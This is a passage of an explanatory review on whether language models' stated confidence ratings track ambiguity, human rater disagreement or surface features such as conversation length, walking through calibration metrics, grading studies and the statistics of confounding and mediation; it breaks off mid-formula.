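# Does a language model's stated confidence track ambiguity or surface features?

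## Stated confidence, ambiguity and human difficulty

Large language models can give a confidence rating with each answer, usually a number from 0 to 100. Developers use these ratings to decide which answers a person should check. Researchers have also compared the ratings with how hard people find the same items, and the ratings are often lower where human judges disagree. The model may be detecting the ambiguity that divides the judges, or the ratings and the disagreement may both depend on something simpler, such as the length of the text.

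For example, a chatbot tutor might ask a high-school student to explain a step in her answer to an algebra problem. She explains part of it and then becomes vague. Two teachers grade the conversation against one line of a rubric (the written scoring guide) and disagree about whether she has shown that she understands the idea. A language model grades the conversation against the same line. It answers "not met" and reports 70% confidence, compared with its usual 90%.

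The model's confidence may have dropped because the vague reply supports either grade, or because the model is poor at grading this line of the rubric. The model may also report less confidence on long inputs whatever they contain, and this conversation ran to four turns where most run to two. We can't tell which explanation is right from one item. Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, examined 2,100 grading decisions of this kind, from mathematics conversations on the learning platform Khan Academy, and left the same question unanswered.

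### Three measures of a model's confidence

Stated, or verbalized, confidence is the number or phrase that a model writes when asked how sure it is. Burleigh's prompt called for a short reason and a grade, followed by an answer to "What is the probability that your scoring judgment is correct?", so the model had already given its grade when it wrote the number.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Token-probability confidence is calculated from these probabilities. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) had seven models grade students' science answers with a yes or a no. They added up the probabilities of the various spellings of "yes" at the verdict, and did the same for "no". A model that assigned 0.93 to "yes" and then wrote it got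 a confidence of 0.93. For answers of several tokens, Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so that long answers didn't score low just because of their length.

A researcher can also run the same prompt several times, with some randomness, and count how often the answers agree. If four runs out of five give "not met", the confidence is 0.8.

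Evidence suggests that different measures of a model's confidence do not reflect a single quantity. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested five small Qwen2.5 models on factual questions and mathematics. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from the models' internal activations whether repeated answers would agree. Its output had a rank correlation of only 0.086 with stated confidence. Two ways of asking for confidence, as a number from 0 to 100 and as a choice among five verbal labels, had a correlation of only 0.13.

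Token probabilities have a similar problem. Kim and Kang kept the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the text before those answers. The average token score was 0.15 after a bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had produced the answer. Agreement between samples can also mislead, because a model can repeat the same mistake. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, put 99 trivia questions to two models. DeepSeek Flash made nine errors, and in four of them all three extra samples gave the same wrong answer. The same happened in two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight errors. These counts are tiny, but they show that a unanimous answer can be wrong. A result about one measure of confidence therefore does not carry over to another without a separate test.

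### Calibration error and AUROC

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how well the confidence numbers match the accuracy behind them. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin $b$ by its share of the answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b)-\mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

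Suppose a model grades 100 conversations. It states 90% confidence on 80 of them and gets 68 (85%) right. It states 70% confidence on the other 20 and gets 12 (60%) right. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model above has 80 right and 20 wrong answers, which make 1,600 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 68 × 8 = 544 pairs and lower confidence in 12 × 12 = 144. The remaining 912 pairs are ties and count as 456, so the AUROC is (544 + 456) / 1,600 = 0.625.

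A model can do well on ECE but badly on AUROC. If this model had stated 80% confidence on every conversation, its ECE would be zero, because it is right 80% of the time, but its AUROC would be only 0.5. Ghosh and colleagues found a similar pattern. After they rescaled stated confidence to fit the models' accuracy, it had a lower ECE than agreement across samples did (0.037 against 0.070), but only half the resolution, which measures how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones.

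Both statistics normally need a right answer, which is uncertain on contested items. If two of three raters say "met", that label is treated as correct, and a model that agrees with the third rater is counted as wrong. AUROC can avoid this problem by measuring how often a model states higher confidence on a unanimous item, where all raters gave the same label, than on a split item, where they disagreed.

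### Ambiguity, missing knowledge and human difficulty

Researchers usually distinguish two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty arises when an item supports more than one reasonable reading or label. Epistemic uncertainty arises when the model lacks the knowledge or skill the item calls for, and more training could reduce it. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that the two are hard to separate completely. Human difficulty is how often people disagree, err, hesitate or feel unsure. Any of the three can occur without the others.

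In the sentence "Ann told Beth that she had won the prize", "she" could be either woman, so the question "Who won?" is ambiguous. Yet every reader in a small group may pick Ann at once and never notice the other reading. These readers lack no relevant knowledge and answer without difficulty.

A question about the colour of a particular village school's door is clear, and anyone in the village can answer it, but a model probably cannot.

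Exams can show human difficulty separately from ambiguity. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, gave 21 models the questions from four tests that real students had taken. Of the third of questions that medical students found hardest on the United States Medical Licensing Examination, 70.4% were solved by more than nine in ten models. The correlation between model difficulty and human difficulty ranged from 0.13 on that exam to 0.39 on SAT mathematics. Questions that were easy for students but that most models failed were rare (1.3% at most).

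The source of the uncertainty also affects how a confidence measure behaves. For *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence wrote 539 questions in three matched versions: one with a single right answer, one with several ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and one without the context needed to answer it. The team then applied 16 uncertainty measures to five models. Having several right answers raised measured uncertainty, but missing context lowered it. A model can therefore look more confident because a question is underspecified, which is the opposite of what we would want in the grading example. However, only one of the 16 measures was a number stated by the model, and short factual questions are very different from graded conversations.

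### Measures of human difficulty

The most common measure of ambiguity is disagreement among raters, which is crude when there are few raters. Three raters grading an item "met" or "not met" can only agree or split two to one. If one in five qualified raters would grade an item "met" and the rest "not met", three raters picked at random will still all agree 52% of the time, and the item will look clear. Careless mistakes can also make clear items look ambiguous. If each rater independently errs on 5% of perfectly clear yes-or-no items, the raters will split on about 14% of those items.

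Researchers can catch some labeling errors. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), annotators explained every label they gave and, at least a month later, judged whether each pair of label and explanation made sense. This exposes labels that even the annotators who gave them no longer accept. Error probably accounts for the smaller part of disagreement in some kinds of data. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two preference datasets in which annotators disagreed on over 30% of examples, and fewer than a quarter of those cases were due purely to error.

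Disagreement between annotators can reflect when they labelled a text as well as the text itself. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), chance-corrected agreement on Setswana tweets was 0.98 when all annotators labelled a tweet within a minute of one another, and 0.65 when more than a day passed between the first and last labels.

Response time gives a finer scale, but people need longer for long texts whether or not the judgment is hard. Burleigh capped each rater's slowest 5% of times, put the raters on a common scale and took the median of the three, but none of these steps removes the effect of length. Time per word comes closer to removing it. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), annotators who disagreed with each other took 338 milliseconds per word and those who agreed took 315, a small but reliable difference.

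Exams provide error rates, often from large samples. The medical licensing data, for example, come from more than 300 students per question. But these error rates require an undisputed answer key, and they describe only the people who took the exam.

Raters can also report their own confidence, as the annotators did for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), but people do not always notice ambiguity. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), annotators were roughly nine times as likely to depart from the consensus label on ambiguous items, yet they made fewer errors on those items by their own standards (an odds ratio of 0.68). The ninefold figure is partly circular because the ambiguity flag came from the annotation patterns themselves. Still, the contrast suggests that people can contradict one another while each feels consistent.

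### Few values, most of them high

Stated confidence is also coarse. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had the model Qwen3-32B label the 872 film-review snippets in the SST-2 test set as positive or negative and give a confidence from 0 to 100. The model used only eight distinct values and gave exactly 95% for over half of its answers. Across four datasets, the five most common values covered 92% of its answers and 96% of those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Letting the models reason first made little difference.

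Later models behave similarly. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and each model used between 15 and 28 of the 101 available numbers. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100% confidence on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. In Burleigh's grading data, Claude Haiku 4.5 used 13 values, GPT-5.4 nano used 36, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite used 3.

Confidence scores also cluster near the top of the scale. When Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues pooled stated and token-probability confidence, 86% of the scores exceeded 0.8. Agreement across samples was no more spread out, with 89.5% of the five-sample votes unanimous.

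Repeated confidence values limit any correlation with human difficulty, because they don't rank the items that share them. Suppose raters split on 10% of items, and a model gives a confidence of 90 on 70% of the items and 70 on the rest. Even if every split item fell in the lower-confidence group, the correlation would reach only 0.51, because that group would also contain twice as many unanimous items as split ones. A weak correlation may therefore result from the coarse confidence scale.

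It is less clear how much information the rounding destroys. Merdjanovska and colleagues recovered a finer score by weighting the possible digits by their token probabilities, which increased the number of distinct values on SST-2 from eight to 630. Averaged over the four datasets, AUROC for correctness rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, so in that case the coarse score had kept most of the available information about correctness. The problem is more serious when the stated number barely varies. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) rightly treats such saturation as a failure of validity as well as calibration, because a number that stays the same from item to item cannot measure anything about the items.

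Because stated confidence is coarse, the drop from 90 to 70 in the grading example is a switch from one habitual number to another. Any gap that a study finds in average confidence between split and unanimous items may largely reflect how often the model makes that switch.

### What the number might follow

A language model's stated confidence might track ambiguity. If so, it should fall when someone rewrites a clear reply so that it supports two grades, with length and vocabulary unchanged, even where the model has all the knowledge it needs.

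Stated confidence might track the model's own chance of error. If so, it should be low on clear but obscure questions and stay high on the medical questions that students fail and models solve. It would still tend to be lower on items that split the raters, because any grader is more likely to disagree with the majority when it is narrow.

The model's stated confidence might instead track surface features, which are properties of the text that a program can measure without understanding it, such as the number of tokens or turns. Burleigh names conversation length, vocabulary and overlap with the rubric as candidates. Any of them could be a confounder, a common cause that moves the stated confidence and the human measure together. If length is the cause, padding a conversation with irrelevant turns should lower the stated confidence. If surface features in general are the cause, a simple predictor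 given only the text should account for much of the variation in stated confidence.

More than one of these can be true at once. A longer conversation gives the student more chances to contradict herself, so it can also be more ambiguous, and the model is then more likely to get the grade wrong.

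## The finding: models state lower confidence where people disagree

### Grading conversations about mathematics

The most direct evidence comes from Burleigh, who wanted to make automated grading cheaper. In a cascade, a small model grades every conversation and passes its lowest-confidence decisions to a larger, more expensive model. This works only if the small model's confidence is low on the hard decisions, so Burleigh compared that confidence with two signs that human graders had found a decision hard.

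Students first answered one of four problems, two in algebra and two in geometry. A chatbot then asked them to explain their reasoning, starting with a fixed question and following up on their replies. A conversation ended when the student satisfied the whole rubric or left, or after four turns. Burleigh took 300 conversations per problem and graded them on seven rubric criteria, which makes 2,100 decisions. Each criterion came with notes for the grader and examples of correct and incomplete work.

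Three expert raters marked each criterion "met" or "not met", and about a quarter of the decisions came out as "met". The raters agreed unanimously on 1,887 decisions (90%) and split on 213. Their median time per decision was 4.1 seconds, and they took nearly one standard deviation longer on split decisions than on unanimous ones. Disagreement and decision time overlap only partly, with a correlation of 0.32.

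Three small models graded the same conversations with extended reasoning switched off: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (Claude Haiku, GPT Nano and Gemini Lite below). The prompt told them to accept synonyms for the rubric's terms, and not to infer understanding from a correct answer to the original problem. It also told them to mark a criterion as met only if they were confident that the student understood it. All three models stated lower confidence on split decisions, and lower confidence where the raters had been slow:

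| Model | Mean confidence, unanimous | Mean confidence, split | Gap | Cohen's d | Rank correlation with response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 0.909 | 0.833 | 0.076 | 1.16 | −0.43 |
| GPT Nano | 0.824 | 0.769 | 0.055 | 0.69 | −0.27 |
| Gemini Lite | 0.994 | 0.980 | 0.014 | 0.53 | −0.18 |

Chance is a very unlikely explanation for any of these differences (p < 0.001 throughout).

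### How a gap of 0.014 can be a medium-sized effect

Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores within the groups:

$$d=\frac{\bar c_{\text{unanimous}}-\bar c_{\text{split}}}{s}$$

Here $s$ is the pooled standard deviation within the two groups. By convention, a $d$ of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The published figures imply an $s$ of about 0.066 for Claude Haiku and 0.026 for Gemini Lite. Gemini Lite's gap is less than a fifth of Claude Haiku's, but its scores vary so little that its $d$ is almost half as large.

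Suppose a model states only 100% or 90%. If it states 90% on 6% of unanimous decisions and on 20% of split ones, its average confidence is 0.994 and 0.980, the same as Gemini Lite's, and d is 0.54. Gemini Lite's scores took three values instead of two, but they were similarly lopsided, with less than 99% stated on only 263 of the 2,100 decisions.

With such scores, d also exaggerates how well confidence separates split decisions from unanimous ones. If confidence followed a bell curve in each group, a d of 0.53 would mean that a random unanimous decision has higher confidence than a random split one 65% of the time, an AUROC of 0.65. In the two-value example, the AUROC is only 0.57 because about three-quarters of the pairs are ties.

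Claude Haiku's result is much stronger. Its d of 1.16 converts to a correlation of about 0.33, so its confidence was as closely related to rater disagreement as the raters' response times were. For all three models, confidence correlated somewhat more strongly with response time than with disagreement. Response time is the finer measure, but it also includes reading time, so text length could explain the stronger correlation.

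### What Burleigh controlled for

Burleigh corrected only the raters' response times and did not control for conversation length, token count, vocabulary or overlap with the rubric. Burleigh notes that a longer conversation gives a model more chances to encounter conflicting evidence and takes a person longer to grade, so confidence and response time could be correlated even if the model detects no ambiguity. Burleigh does not report whether the split conversations were longer.

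Conversation length is a plausible explanation for the lower confidence. The conversation is short if a student explains the idea at once, but students who keep giving partial answers get more questions, up to the limit of four turns, so long conversations probably contain more borderline cases. A model that simply lowered its confidence on long inputs would then also state lower confidence on split decisions.

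The results also pool seven criteria, some of which were harder to apply than others. Chance-corrected agreement between raters (Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect) ranged from 0.71 to 0.91. A model might state lower confidence whenever it grades against a vague criterion, whether or not the conversation is borderline. This is unlikely to explain all of Claude Haiku's 0.076 gap. If a quarter of the labels on each criterion are "met", those kappas correspond to splits on roughly 5% to 16% of decisions. That range is too narrow to produce more than about 0.025 of the gap, even if all the variation in Claude Haiku's confidence came from differences between criteria.

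The verdict might also affect stated confidence. The prompt set a higher bar for "met" than for "not met", and a model may tend to state different confidence for the two. If one verdict is more common among split decisions, this tendency would create a confidence gap between split decisions and the rest. Burleigh does not break down confidence by verdict and tried only one wording of the confidence question.

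### Other tasks and other measures

Other comparisons of stated confidence with human judgments are less clear. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026), GPT-5 decided which of two stories was closer to a third and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. Two people judged each of 100 such sets and rated their own confidence. GPT-5 gave the top rating to 69 sets, and on those it agreed with the human judgments 92.8% of the time. On the other 31, its agreement works out at about 55%, close to chance. But GPT-5 also gave the top rating to some sets where the human annotator was unsure, and there agreement was only about two-thirds. The two annotators disagreed on only 14 sets, too few for a useful comparison with the sets they agreed on.

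People's own confidence is a different measure from their disagreement. For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), annotators judged whether a text or a picture supported a statement. They were most confident on the items they labelled unanimously, but still fairly confident on the ones they disagreed about.

Stated confidence can also stay high on material that people dispute. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) tested how well a model could predict the split in annotators' labels for sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, a dataset built to record such disagreement. The model's stated confidence averaged above 90 out of 100, although its prediction error was three times what would be expected from the sampling of annotators. Its confidence was no lower on the pairs where its predictions were worse.

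Content moderation provides a clearer counterexample. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) used 142,658 online comments for which the share of raters who found each comment toxic was known. A commercial decision model, not built specially for moderation, gave the probability that each comment was toxic, and Yadav counted probabilities near 0.5 as uncertain. This uncertainty had a rank correlation of −0.04 with human disagreement. The model often gave probabilities far from 0.5 to sarcastic or coded comments that divided the raters. It outputs its probabilities directly, so they are not stated confidence in the usual sense. Yadav also asked the language model gpt-oss-120b for probabilities, and it did little better. On a subset of 435 comments, its AUROC for finding the most disputed ones was 0.58.

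On the full set, a logistic regression that used only words and word pairs reached an AUROC of 0.70. It had the advantage of training on the raters' own labels, but this still shows that vocabulary alone can predict much of the disagreement. The decision model had more information than its single probability conveyed. When Yadav combined its uncertainty on six narrower questions, such as whether the comment was an insult or a threat, the AUROC rose from 0.46 to 0.75.

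Several studies use the probabilities a model assigns to possible scores or labels. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compares the spread of a judge model's token probabilities over the possible scores with the spread of human scores. On 961 pairs of chatbot answers, the rank correlation between the two spreads was 0.19 to 0.27 for GPT-4o, depending on the prompt. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was 0.14 to 0.24 when the model scored the answers and about zero when it only picked the better one.

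In the same study, both models then rated 1,000 responses on five attributes. The correlations for GPT-4o were 0.36 for correctness, 0.32 for coherence and 0.24 for helpfulness, but 0.02 for complexity and −0.01 for verbosity. Llama's correlations were lower but followed the same pattern. This counts against the simplest version of the length explanation. A response's length is the same for every attribute, so if length made people and models less certain about everything, the correlation should appear for all five.

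However, length could still affect some attributes more than others, since a long response contains more claims that might be wrong. The rating scale could also produce the pattern. Scores near the top of the scale have little room to vary, so if everyone gives excellent responses top marks for correctness, human and model spreads will both be small on those responses. Attributes rated mostly in the middle would not show this effect. Wang and colleagues do not report the correlations with average score held constant.

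*Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) similarly measured how strongly a model concentrated its probability on one label. On BABE, a dataset of news sentences labelled for bias, annotators agreed more on sentences where OpenAI's Luna and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 had more concentrated probabilities. The relationship was weaker and less regular for Qwen3-32B.

A model can also express uncertainty by declining to choose. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three law-trained annotators answered 14 questions about each of 220 US Supreme Court opinions. Each question offered two opposing positions, such as following a law's text or following its purpose, and a third option, "Unknown/Hard to Say". All ten models tested chose the third option more often when the annotators split two to one than when they were unanimous, and most often when all three gave different answers.

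The annotators could also choose the third option, "Unknown/Hard to Say". With three annotators and three options, every three-way split includes that answer, as do some two-to-one splits. The models may therefore appear to share the annotators' hesitation because they agree with an annotator who thought the opinion didn't address the question, not because they detect that it supports two readings. A fairer test would use only the questions on which every annotator took a position, and compare those where they agreed with those where they split. Zheng and colleagues do not report this comparison.

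### The model's own chance of error

Models tend to make mistakes on the same items that people disagree about. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each conversation turn. A model giving yes-or-no judgments scored 0.93 against their labels where all five agreed, and 0.755 where no label had a majority. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reanalysed 14 annotation studies and found the same pattern. A model that tracked only its own chance of error would therefore state lower confidence on these items without detecting any ambiguity.

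Burleigh does not give accuracy separately for split and unanimous decisions, but we can estimate it from the calibration figures. Gemini Lite was overconfident almost everywhere, so its accuracy is roughly its average confidence minus its calibration error. This gives 93% on unanimous decisions and 61% on split ones, which together reproduce its overall accuracy of 89.5%. Similar estimates for Claude Haiku are 95% and 62%, and for GPT Nano 92% and 59%. Between unanimous and split decisions, Claude Haiku's confidence fell by about 8 points, while its accuracy fell by about 33.

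Burleigh also does not report whether the gap remains among decisions that the model graded correctly, but the published numbers suggest that it would. Claude Haiku's AUROC for correctness was 0.857, which for bell-shaped scores means that its confidence was about 0.09 lower on wrong answers than on right ones. Given the 33-point difference in accuracy, this accounts for only about 0.03 of the 0.076 gap. If confidence depended only on whether the answer was right, producing the whole gap would require a difference of about 0.23, or three and a half standard deviations, which would separate right from wrong answers almost perfectly. For GPT Nano, the same calculation shows that the difference in accuracy accounts for about 0.02 of the 0.055 gap.

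Even if the confidence gap remained after we kept only the model's correct answers, the model's own chance of error could still explain it, because a model can be right on an item that it had a high chance of getting wrong. Suppose a model's stated confidence always equals its chance of being right, which is 95% on every unanimous item and 62% on every split one. Its correct answers alone would show the same gap, although its confidence reflects only its own reliability. A better test would compare split items with unanimous items that the model is equally likely to get wrong. If confidence is still lower on the split items, the model's chance of error cannot be the whole explanation.

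That test depends on knowing what counts as an error, which is difficult when raters split. Suppose 60% of qualified raters would mark a conversation "met". If three of them grade it and split, the majority label will be "met" 60% of the time and "not met" 40%. A model that always gave the more popular answer would still be marked wrong in 40% of those splits. So the three models' accuracy of about 60% on split decisions could reflect good judgment on evenly balanced conversations or poor judgment on clear ones where one rater made a careless mistake, and three labels per decision are too few to tell which.

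The same problem affects any measure of how well confidence predicts correctness. Claude Haiku's AUROC for correctness was 0.876 on unanimous decisions and 0.620 on split ones. GPT Nano's fell from 0.778 to 0.595, and Gemini Lite's from 0.720 to 0.512, which is close to chance. If the majority label on a split decision depends partly on which raters happened to grade it, no confidence score could predict it well.

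Burleigh's cascades suggest that Claude Haiku's low confidence partly reflected its own weaknesses and partly reflected decisions that were also hard for a stronger model. On the 139 decisions where Claude Haiku stated less than 77% confidence, its chance-corrected agreement with the human majority was 0.21. Claude Opus 4.6, which graded them independently, reached 0.47, compared with 0.82 over all decisions. The difficulty the two models shared could come from ambiguity, unreliable human labels or some feature of the text that both models handle poorly.

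In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) tested more directly whether models know their own weaknesses. They asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, and compared the yes-or-no replies with actual performance. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which questions were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. When one model said yes and another said no, the first was barely more likely to do better on that question, and this advantage disappeared after Moran and Whiting adjusted for each model's overall success rate. Mathematics looked like an exception only because models trained to reason at length tried to solve the problem before saying whether they could.

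These results weaken the idea that stated confidence reflects private knowledge of a model's own limits. They fit a broader version of the own-error explanation, in which models share a general sense of what is hard and apply it to themselves. That sense could come from simple cues in the question. But Moran and Whiting did not measure human disagreement. They also asked whether a model could answer, or could have answered without extra context, whereas Burleigh asked how likely a verdict already given was to be correct.

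Another approach uses questions with no right answer. Moore, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Human-Aligned Large Language Model Uncertainty*, took 38 opinion questions from Pew Research Center surveys, each with at least 5,000 human responses. They measured human disagreement by entropy, which is zero when everyone gives the same answer and highest when answers are evenly divided. They compared this entropy with eight measures of uncertainty in open Llama and Mistral models. One of the best measures was the entropy of the model's ten most probable next tokens, which correlated with human entropy at 0.3 or more for most models. A combination of several measures predicted human entropy with a correlation of about 0.5 on questions not used to fit it.

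These questions have no wrong answers, so the model's chance of error cannot explain the correlation. Some of it might come from the number of answer options. A question with five options allows more entropy than one with two, for both people and models, and Moore and colleagues did not rescale entropy to remove this effect. With only 38 questions, a single correlation of 0.3 also falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

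None of the eight measures was a confidence number written by the model. The closest was the one Moore and colleagues call self-reported. They showed the model its own answer and recorded the probabilities it assigned to calling that answer "best" or "worst". For most models, this measure's correlation with human disagreement was below 0.3.

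## How a shared cause produces the correlation, and what statistical control removes

Even if every conversation in a dataset were clear, length alone could lower a model's stated confidence and make human raters disagree. Suppose each of three raters makes a careless mistake on 2% of short conversations and on 8% of long ones, where there is more to read. They will split on about 6% of the short conversations and 22% of the long ones. If the model also states lower confidence on long conversations, it will be less confident on average when raters split than when they agree, even though none of the conversations is ambiguous.

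### From causal paths to a correlation

Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, call this arrangement a fork. One arrow runs from length to stated confidence and another from length to human disagreement, so confidence and disagreement correlate even though neither influences the other.

To work out the size of that correlation, put all three variables on a standard scale, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and assume that the effects follow straight lines. Write $L$ for length, $C$ for stated confidence and $D$ for human disagreement:

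$$C = aL + e_C, \qquad D = bL + e_D$$

Here $a$ is the change in confidence, in standard deviations, when length rises by one standard deviation, and $b$ is the same for disagreement. The terms $e_C$ and $e_D$ stand for everything else that affects the two measures. If they are unrelated to length and to each other, the correlation between confidence and disagreement is the product of the two effects:

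$$r_{CD} = ab$$

In an invented example, length has a correlation of −0.5 with stated confidence and +0.5 with disagreement. If the model responds only to length, confidence and disagreement will have a correlation of −0.25, the product of those two correlations. The model would then appear less confident where people disagree, and with just 200 items the correlation would be highly significant.

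The product rule also limits what a single confounder can do. No correlation can be larger than 1, so a cause that accounts for the whole correlation between two measures must be related to each of them at least as strongly as they are to each other. In Burleigh's grading data, Claude Haiku's confidence had a correlation of −0.43 with the raters' response times. Length could explain all of that only if its correlations with confidence and response time were both at least 0.43 in size, or about 0.66 each if they were equal. For disagreement, where Claude Haiku's correlation was about −0.33, the equal values would be 0.57. (These are rough figures, because the −0.43 is a rank correlation.)

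Those are strong relationships. A correlation of 0.66 between length and response time is plausible, but it is less obvious that length could predict rater disagreement so well. Several surface features combined might predict it that well, even if no single feature could.

### The correlation left after controlling for length

Now suppose that the observed correlation in the invented example is −0.40, more than the −0.25 that length would produce. The partial correlation measures what is left. One predicts confidence from length with a straight line, does the same for disagreement, and correlates the two sets of prediction errors. This is equivalent to

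$$r_{CD\cdot L}=\frac{r_{CD}-r_{CL}\,r_{DL}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{CL}^2)(1-r_{DL}^2)}}$$

and with the invented numbers it gives

$$\frac{-0.40-(-0.5)(0.5)}{\sqrt{0.75\times 0.75}}=\frac{-0.15}{0.75}=-0.20$$

Controlling for length removes half of the correlation. Taken at face value, the remaining half means that the model's confidence also tracks something else that makes people disagree. That could be ambiguity, but it could also be vocabulary or the model's own chance of error, because the calculation doesn't control for either.

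The linear adjustment also assumes that confidence changes by the same amount with each additional turn. If a model's confidence holds steady for three turns and drops at the fourth, the adjustment will remove only part of the effect of length. Burleigh's conversations had at most four turns, so a simple alternative would be to compare split and unanimous decisions separately at each number of turns, which requires no assumption about how confidence changes with length.

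### Imperfect measures of the confounder

Word count is only a rough measure of how hard a text is to read. Fifty words of small talk are easier to read than fifty words about similar triangles. If reading load is what affects raters and the model, controlling for word count removes only part of its effect on the correlation.

Statisticians describe the quality of a measure by its reliability, the share of its variance that comes from the thing it is supposed to measure. Suppose word count measures reading load with a reliability of 0.6. Its correlations of −0.5 and +0.5 then understate those of reading load itself, which we recover by dividing by √0.6. They become −0.645 and +0.645, and their product is −0.25/0.6 = −0.417. The corrected partial correlation is

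$$\frac{-0.40+0.417}{1-0.417}\approx +0.03$$

So the apparent tracking disappears. If the reliability were 0.8 instead, −0.13 would remain. The same data can therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on a reliability that the researcher may be unable to estimate.

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, use simulated data to show that controlling for an unreliable measure of a shared cause can leave much of the correlation in place. In their example, ice-cream sales and swimming-pool deaths both rise on hot days, and over 120 simulated days they had a correlation of 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot the day felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, reduced it only to 0.33. In 10,000 repetitions of the simulation, the correlation adjusted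 for these ratings was statistically significant 92% of the time, although ice cream never had any effect on deaths.

A larger sample makes this worse, because it gives the test more power to detect the part of the confounding that the adjustment missed. In another of Westfall and Yarkoni's calculations, with weak correlations of 0.2, a reliability of 0.8 and 30,000 observations, the test gave a false positive 25% of the time instead of the intended 5%. In the word count example, if the model responds only to reading load, its confidence would still have a correlation of −0.22 with disagreement after an adjustment for word count. That correlation would be about ten standard errors from zero in a dataset the size of Burleigh's. A tiny p-value after controlling for length would therefore be weak evidence that the model detects ambiguity.

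Westfall and Yarkoni also found that false positives were most common when reliability was moderate. Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, traced this pattern to an assumption that the predictor and the confounder are measured equally badly. They proved that when the predictor is measured perfectly, a more reliable measure of the confounder always leaves a smaller spurious correlation. Researchers should use a better measure of reading load than word count when they have one.

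Random noise in the other two variables does less harm. Coarse confidence scores and having few raters weaken the correlations, but they cannot create a partial correlation where none exists if the confounder is measured accurately.

### When length is part of the effect

Controlling for length can also remove too much. In the Khan Academy conversations, a vague reply led the chatbot to ask another question, so ambiguity made conversations longer. If the extra length then lowered the model's confidence, length was a mediator, a step on the path from ambiguity to confidence. Holding length fixed would block that part of ambiguity's effect, a mistake Cinelli and colleagues call overcontrol bias. It is debatable whether a model that responds to ambiguity only through length has detected it, since irrelevant padding would have lowered its confidence just as much.

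Length can also affect stated confidence and disagreement indirectly, by making texts more ambiguous. A longer text may give a student more room to say two things that don't fit together. Suppose that this is the only way length affects the model and the raters, and that ambiguity has a correlation of 0.79 with length, −0.63 with stated confidence and +0.63 with disagreement. Multiplying along the paths gives correlations of −0.5 between length and confidence, +0.5 between length and disagreement, and −0.40 between confidence and disagreement.

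The three correlations are the same as before, but now the entire −0.40 comes from ambiguity, so the partial correlation of −0.20 understates by half how strongly the model's confidence tracks ambiguity.

This is the same model as the one with the unreliable word count, except that the reliability is 0.625 instead of 0.6. In both, one hidden variable drives confidence, disagreement and word count. If that variable is reading load, the language model detects no ambiguity, whereas if it is ambiguity, the language model's confidence tracks it well. The correlations are identical either way, so collecting more data on the same three variables won't show which explanation is right. Similarly, Zoh and colleagues point out that reversing the arrow between the predictor and the third variable, which turns a confounder into a mediator, leaves every correlation unchanged. Separating the explanations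 requires changing length without changing ambiguity, for instance by adding placebo turns, which are exchanges that contain no relevant information.

Sometimes outside information allows a better adjustment. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, wanted to remove the effect of answer length from several uncertainty measures, most of them based on token probabilities. They fitted a straight line that predicted a model's uncertainty from the length of its answer, and subtracted the prediction. For translation, where length had almost no relation to quality, they stopped there. For summaries and grade-school mathematics, length and quality were related. Longer solutions to mathematics problems, for example, were more often wrong, probably because harder problems need more steps. So Vashurin and colleagues estimated that trend from answers of known quality and put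 it back:

$$u_{\text{adjusted}} = u - \hat u(\ell) - \hat q(\ell)$$

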